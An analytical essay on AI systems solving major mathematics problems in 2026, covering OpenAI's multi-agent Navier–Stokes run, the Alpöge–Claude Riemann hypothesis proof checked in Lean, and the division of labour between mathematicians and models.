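*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which short attempts are nearly worthless, however many there are. Models had to work out which of two destinations in a network of points was connected to the starting point. The simplest network consists of two separate paths with the labels shuffled. The analysis of this case assumes that a model can look up only one point's neighbours at a time. An attempt that examines fewer than about half as many points as one path contains gives no information about which destination is right, so its answer is a guess, and a vote among a million such attempts is no better than a coin toss.

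In a harder version, the route passes through a series of junctions, where the model has to choose between a short path and a long one. The number of lookups a single long attempt needs grows in proportion to the number of junctions. Attempts slightly too short for this do barely better than guessing, and the number of such attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues then tested a small model trained for the task and an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In both, over some range of lengths, slightly shorter reasoning required many more attempts to compensate.

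The results on ordinary mathematics are mixed. *L1* (2025) compared longer reasoning with a vote among several attempts that used the same number of tokens in total, and voting was almost always worse. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models did better on competition mathematics and programming when they produced separate solutions than when each solution built on earlier ones. The paper attributes much of the gap to models' tendency to stay close to answers they have already seen instead of exploring others.

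In *L1*, a single line of reasoning could continue for longer, whereas in the 2026 paper the model could see old solutions while writing a new one. Old solutions contain mistakes as well as correct steps, and the experiments on fixation found that models can get stuck on their own mistakes, so keeping everything can be worse than keeping nothing. The enormous advantage in the calculation comes from keeping only steps that have passed a check.

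### Tao on breadth and depth

In March 2026 Tao told Patel that AI tools "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth". He knew of three attempts to run leading models on all the Erdős problems, about 600 of which were still unsolved. The models had made minor observations and found that some problems already had published solutions, but had produced no new solutions on their own. In the same interview, he put the success rate on any given problem at perhaps 1% or 2%.

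His percentages are averages, so the difference between the two sets of 100 problems matters here. If each of the 600 remaining problems had a 1% chance of being solved on every pass, three passes should have solved about 18 of them. Since they apparently solved none, most of the remaining problems probably had a much lower chance with the models of that time, and repeating the passes a hundred times might have solved few of them.

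Tao proposed using AI to explore whole fields and make the easy observations, leaving human experts to work on the "islands of difficulty" that remained. Patel drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts, arguing that although nobody can make a million copies of Tao, once a model reaches a certain level, a company can run it on every problem at that level at the same time.

Tao (2026) soon changed his assessment, writing on 3 September that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was "increasingly realistic". OpenAI's agents found one two days later.

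### From Euler to Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids with viscosity, or internal friction, move. The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must always keep moving smoothly. Its official statement has four versions: A and B, in which the motion stays smooth, and C and D, in which it can break down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that narrows, stretches and spins faster. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

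OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the run. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They decided to try their new model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. They divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

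OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. One was whether the motion of a fluid without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe, can break down when no outside force acts on it. Nearly 100 agents worked together on this for about 50 hours and proved that it can. The researchers had not expected this, and it persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents over from the others and included the Euler solution in the agents' prompts. OpenAI also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training when it became available during the effort.

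The groups at first explored different approaches. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. In Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The group that solved the problem had received some of these prompts. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

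### 440 working years in four days

The figures in OpenAI's account allow a rough estimate of the scale:

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Hours | About 50 | About 88 |
| Agent-hours, at most | 5,000 | 880,000 |
| Working years of 2,000 hours, at most | 2.5 | 440 |
| Messages between agents | Not stated | 2.7 million |
| Output tokens | Not stated | About 130 billion |

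The estimate of 440 years holds only if all 10,000 agents worked from the first hour to the last, which they probably did not. If the Euler group started at the beginning and the large group reached full size only when the Euler group finished, the large group had about 38 hours left. That would make 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 working years.

An agent's hour also differs greatly from a person's. Dividing 130 billion tokens by 880,000 hours gives about 148,000 tokens, or 370 pages, an hour. Much of this would have been trial and error that a mathematician might do mentally or skip. The comparison with working years therefore gives an idea of how much activity fitted into four days, but not how long a team of people would have needed.

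Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million. The work used a different model, whose cost per token may have been higher or lower.

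The agents wrote an average of 13 million tokens each. If the new model's context window was about as large as GPT-6 Astra's, each agent would have filled it more than twelve times, and anything learned early in the run would have had to reach the later stages through summaries, files or messages. The agents sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens (about 120 pages) they wrote. They seem to have worked mostly separately while regularly telling each other what they had found.

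### Breadth with retained progress

The run made more parallel attempts than any group of mathematicians could, but those attempts were far from independent. Agents shared findings within their group, and researchers passed insights between groups. The whole effort started from the Euler solution, which had taken up to 5,000 agent-hours to reach. With the researchers' help, the system did something very like the climbing from handhold to handhold that Tao had found missing in March.

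The formula for independent attempts therefore does not describe the run. Its *p* would have changed as the prompts improved, and again with the switch to the newer model. The hundred agents that share each verified step are a better comparison, although OpenAI does not say that every insight was checked before it was passed on. A message might have contained a proved lemma, a promising idea or a warning about a dead end.

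Many separate attempts might have been enough, but the run OpenAI describes can't show it. The run had only one outcome, and the model, the prompts and the number of agents changed along the way. The newer model may have contributed more than the shared insights did. To test whether separate attempts are enough, OpenAI could give one version of the model the bare problem and 130 billion tokens, divided among agents that never communicate. A second set of agents, with the same model and number of tokens, could share their results. Success by the isolated agents would be strong evidence against the fifth premise.

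The run counts more clearly against other parts of the argument. Progress did build up, as the first premise requires, but the system's own progress took less than four days rather than years. Most of that progress must also have been passed on as text. OpenAI kept training the model during the run but does not report using the agents' work on Navier–Stokes as training data.

### A head start from other people's work

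The agents' proof also relied heavily on the work of two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. Most people working on these problems had used computer simulations to look for breakdowns. In his 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa introduced a method that needed no computer. It combines an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that breaks down. By 2023 the pair had used it on a version of the Euler equations.

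Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough for the rules of the prize problem. The remaining task was to build a similar series whose combined force was smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already supplied some of the *m* steps in the calculation, and the agents could start from there. According to Quanta Magazine, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called the two of them the heroes of the story.

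It is less certain whether the run also benefited from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been developing the same method with several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster raised the possibility that their private material in Codex had contributed.

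OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. The two Euler results differ, since OpenAI's involves no outside force. Scientific American reports that Bubeck also said the two Euler proofs used totally different methods, and adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. That similarity could come just from the published work that both teams used.

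If the rumours were the only connection, OpenAI learned little more from them than that some problems of this kind were within reach. If the pair's unpublished work did influence the model, the agents started with even more of other people's progress than OpenAI describes, which makes the run still weaker evidence of what many parallel attempts can achieve on their own.

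## Human researchers as the memory of a joint project

Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on fluid equations for about a year before they reached their Euler proof in August, using models from several companies. A model could start any session with no memory of the last one, but the two mathematicians remembered what they had tried. Models may generally make discoveries this way, with a person keeping track of the project while the model contributes its skill for a few hours at a time. If so, the successes of 2026 would do little to weaken the five-premise argument, which assumes that no human partner remembers the work for the model.

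Remembering a project involves several jobs, and one person need not do all of them. Somebody has to choose the problem, keep track of failed routes, recognise a promising partial result, supply analogies, decide whether to continue, and explain the result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most important case, and Alpöge has written about who did what.

### From 6 October to 16 November

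Alpöge, a number theorist from Harvard's Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic, announced the proof in a four-page letter, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In the letter, Alpöge traces the argument to a method of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, for curves over finite number systems.

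Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. He built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if his had that degree, there could be at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial is zero five times over at each solution, as (*x* − 2)^5 is at 2, then each solution uses up five of the 100 zeros, and there can be at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians call this repetition multiplicity, and they usually check it by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear how to get multiplicity in the setting of the original hypothesis.

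The letter includes a timeline. Its main steps, in simplified form, are:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI's release includes a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalised hypothesis, do not exist. Alpöge recognises Stepanov's method in it, without multiplicity |
| 9 October | A kind of differentiation on a special elliptic curve gives numbers divisible by high powers of certain primes |
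| 19 October | An equation from Stepanov's simpler setting gets a counterpart for whole numbers |
| 20 October | The work switches for good to a weighted sum over the primes |
| 16 November | The generalised Riemann hypothesis |

(The generalised hypothesis makes the same statement about Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.)

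The work took 41 days and, Alpöge writes, came together late on a Sunday night, presumably 15 November. But he had been preparing for much longer. As a student he secretly planned to attack the problem decades later, and he tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it. That preparation probably helped him on 6 October. Another argument in OpenAI's release proved a stronger result than the one about Landau–Siegel zeros, so he was interested in the weaker result for its method.

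OpenAI's model had written that proof, and Alpöge developed the idea with Claude, a rival company's model. He thus carried an idea from one AI system to another, which he could do because OpenAI had published the proof as an ordinary paper that a number theorist could read.

### Where Claude overtook him

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the letter in which Alpöge claims two contributions. He had found two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem and was trying to combine them. He calls one of these ideas "already new and shocking". He then guided the work to a situation in the real problem that matched the simplified one.

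He credits Claude with the step he finds most surprising, which was suggesting how long a chain of theta lifts should be. The ideas from the toy setting had led them both to consider these lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function on one mathematical space into a symmetric function on another. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity, so a chain of lifts imitates a polynomial with a zero of high multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of 1,000.

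By then Alpöge was, in his own words, out of his element, because he had never mastered the theory of symmetric functions on these larger spaces. For some later parts of the argument, he paraphrases an AI-written summary and warns that the result may make no sense. Claude compiled the timeline after a search, so Alpöge didn't write that from memory either.

Alpöge remembered the direction of the work, but he did not have the whole project in his head at the end. The finished proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, or more than 400,000 for each of the 41 days, which is more than anyone could have read in that time. Most of the detail must have passed between sessions as code and other text. Maier notes that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments, so it shows what Claude proved but doesn't explain why each result was wanted.

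Alpöge's letter is the main evidence for this division of labour, but he works for the company that sells Claude. He published the letter a day after the company's stock-market debut, though he rejects any cynical reading of the timing. He also left out a longer account of how he and Claude found the pieces "through incredible confusion", because a mathematician he trusted told him to get to the point. That account might have shown which failed routes mattered, and whether he remembered them himself or they were recorded in a file.

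### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody needs to trust the letter to accept the theorem. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), certified the proof a day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The volunteers confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
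2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly altered one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers by other programmers in other languages.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, which addresses the worry that the 17 million lines might pass only because of a flaw in Lean itself. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

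None of these checks explains the proof, though, and Maier observes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from beginning to end.

### Did it have to be Alpöge?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone and needed Alpöge, a brilliant mathematician, to steer it for months. He quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus adds that if general AI had arrived, it would not have needed a human guide.

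Alpöge guided the work, but that doesn't prove Claude needed him. The closest thing to a comparison is the attempt in August, when Jarred Sumner, a non-mathematician at Anthropic, gave Claude little more than encouragement and got a better bound on the zeros instead of a proof. Claude succeeded three months later, working with Alpöge. This fits Marcus's view, but OpenAI had published the crucial method in the meantime, and the model may have improved too. If someone had given Claude the October proof in August and mentioned Stepanov, it might have needed no further help.

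In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) writes that Alpöge has perhaps done more than anyone else to get new theorems out of AI, but that outsiders can't tell how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing. The proof came from an internal model, but Alpöge and Buckmaster used OpenAI's commercial models for their work on fluids, so special access probably doesn't explain all of Alpöge's success.

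Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison leaves out Alpöge's agency and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement. The comparison also leaves out how hard it is to find the right book. A library that contains every possible book is useless to anyone without a good sense of where to look, and Alpöge claims in his letter to have made that kind of contribution.

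His choice of problem may have mattered as much as his mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, put the chance at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A model that chose its own projects by such estimates would probably have worked on something else. The weakness is more in judgment than in memory, and Sumner's "keep going" was enough to get around it in August.

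### Two other collaborations

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a smaller problem in more detail. It arose while the computer scientist Donald Knuth was writing about networks for a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. In a grid of *m* × *m* × *m* points, three arrows leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1 and wrapping round at the edge. The problem is to divide all the arrows into three round trips, each of which visits every point exactly once. With *m* = 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, and each trip uses 27 arrows.

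Knuth had solved this case and wanted a method for every larger *m*. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions for each *m* from 4 to 16, which made a general method seem likely. In February 2026, Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which made 31 explorations in about an hour. In a late one, Claude re-examined a solution from an earlier computer search and found that many of the choices depended on a single coordinate. Its next program worked for every odd *m* that Stappers tried, and Knuth wrote the proof. The even case remained open for about another week, until other people solved it with OpenAI's models.

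Stappers told Claude to record its progress in a file after every program, but he had to keep reminding it. He also had to restart it after errors, and some earlier results were lost. The memory that mattered was therefore mostly written down, and Stappers's job was to make sure Claude kept writing. Knuth had been stuck for weeks, but little of what he learned in that time seems to have reached Claude beyond the problem statement.

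Alpöge and Buckmaster needed much more human memory for their proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster has described most of their year as slow. They worked through the literature and improved preliminary results, first showing that the equations for fluid seeping through porous material can break down. In mid-August they extended this to the Euler equations. They used results on easier equations to work on harder ones, and they knew which to try next.

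Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. According to Tao, the pair then spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form. Buckmaster could explain some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone, which Tao found a refreshing change from communicating through AI.

| Job | Riemann hypothesis | Knuth's cycles | Euler with a force |
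|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge | Knuth | Alpöge and Buckmaster |
| Remembering failed routes | Not reported | A file, with reminders from Stappers | Not reported |
| Recognising a partial result | Alpöge | Claude | Not reported |
| Supplying an analogy | Alpöge, then Claude | Claude | Earlier human work on similar equations |
| Deciding to continue | Alpöge | Stappers | Alpöge and Buckmaster |
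| Explaining the result | Nobody fully, so far | Knuth | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

In all three cases, people chose the problem and decided to continue. Keeping track of failed approaches, the job that sounds most like memory, is the least well documented, and in the one case with a clear record, they were recorded in a text file. The view that models succeed because people remember for them is therefore only partly right. People contributed a good deal, but much of it was judgment about what to work on and what to take seriously. Long experience helps with that judgment, but a perfect record of earlier sessions would not necessarily give it to a model.

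### Tao's forecast

In his March interview with Patel, Tao said he expected people working with AI to dominate mathematics for much longer than many think. Whether he looks right eight months later depends on what "dominate" means.

If it means solving the most problems, the forecast has done badly. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, and that approach solved far more problems than any collaboration with a published record. Navier–Stokes is a mixed case because OpenAI's researchers directed the effort, but Codex consolidated the insights that passed between groups, and the agents found the proof.

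The forecast has been more accurate on the hardest problems. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts used in October. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that Navier–Stokes can break down without an outside force, which OpenAI's agents had needed. Mathematicians led the work in both cases, though AI did much of it.

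One attempt made without AI went less well. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who was trying to prove the generalised hypothesis by a different route. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

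Collaborations may also last because people want proofs they can read. OpenAI's agents proved in early September that the Euler equations can break down without a force. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, again with heavy use of AI, wrote a proof of the same fact for human readers. Mathematicians wanted this second proof even though the problem was already solved. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists it first of the day's three results because it is the most "digested".

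The history of chess suggests collaboration could still be short-lived. De Toffoli and Duede quote Buckmaster, who called the Navier–Stokes solution a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person with a chess program could beat a program alone. Then the programs improved until a human partner added almost nothing. In the Riemann project, Alpöge's part also shrank over six weeks, though he had to point Claude in the right direction at the start.

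### When nobody understands the proof

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis at once. Thousands of published results assume it and now hold without that assumption. In that sense, knowledge can accumulate even when nobody understands the proof. But the next researcher also needs to know which ideas made the proof work, and those are hard to find in 17 million uncommented lines.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. On this view, Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Now that a proof can exist without that understanding, releasing it lets everyone work on understanding it. Alpöge did withhold a prose version that he and Claude had generated,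 which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 520 days.

People quickly began working to understand the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into fourteen components. Most of the difficulty lies in one estimate, which limits how far a weighted sum over the primes can rise above its expected value. The hypothesis follows from that limit in two steps that are more familiar. Rubinstein has used several AI models to draft a 265-page account for readers trained in classical number theory, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

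On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page. This is less than half a percent of the original length. They also released a more readable version of 300,000 lines. Much of the original length was evidently unnecessary, as Alpöge had predicted. The shorter code is not yet an explanation of the proof, and Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

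Experts needed far less time for the quasi-Riemann proof. OpenAI released it on 6 October, and by 19 October Quanta Magazine had reported that human experts had unpacked it. Radziwiłł, Dunn and the other number theorists who studied it already had years of understanding, and the paper connected things they knew. The full proof draws on so many fields that perhaps no single person has the background to read it that way. On first impression, it seemed to Tao to use the full power of several of the most advanced theories in modern number theory. He expected it would help to have a human author to ask, but Alpöge can answer only for the parts he knows.

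Even a readable paper can mislead people about what a computer has checked. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not match the written one. The theorem is proved either way, but someone who studies the paper to learn why it is true will learn a different argument from the one Lean accepted.

Five days before OpenAI announced that solution, Tao warned that a mainly AI-generated answer could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He explained that the answer has little direct use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their calculations work. Mathematicians valued the problem largely because working on it might produce new methods. If a machine supplies the answer in a form nobody can learn from, mathematicians lose a reason to develop those methods and may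 gain nothing in return.

Tao has also looked for ways to avoid this. After publishing a sketch of the October proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, he challenged readers to explore its ideas through an older and better-understood problem (Tao, 2026, *An experimental AI-math challenge*). He wanted to see whether AI could add to people's understanding rather than replace it. William Banks and Bryce Kerr have since written papers that explain and simplify the same proof. So within weeks, people had made shared knowledge of the OpenAI result that had started Alpöge on his way to the Riemann hypothesis.

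Such work depends on a supply of people who know the field, and they have traditionally learned it by solving problems that an expert could solve faster. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, recalls that his supervisor gave him a thesis problem in 2011 to teach him the techniques, though the supervisor could probably have solved it over a weekend. Fifteen years later, Shepherd tried the same problem with AI to see how such research works. A student who gives the problem to AI from the start may get the theorem without the training. That student would be less likely to recognise an old method in a new proof, as Alpöge did in October.
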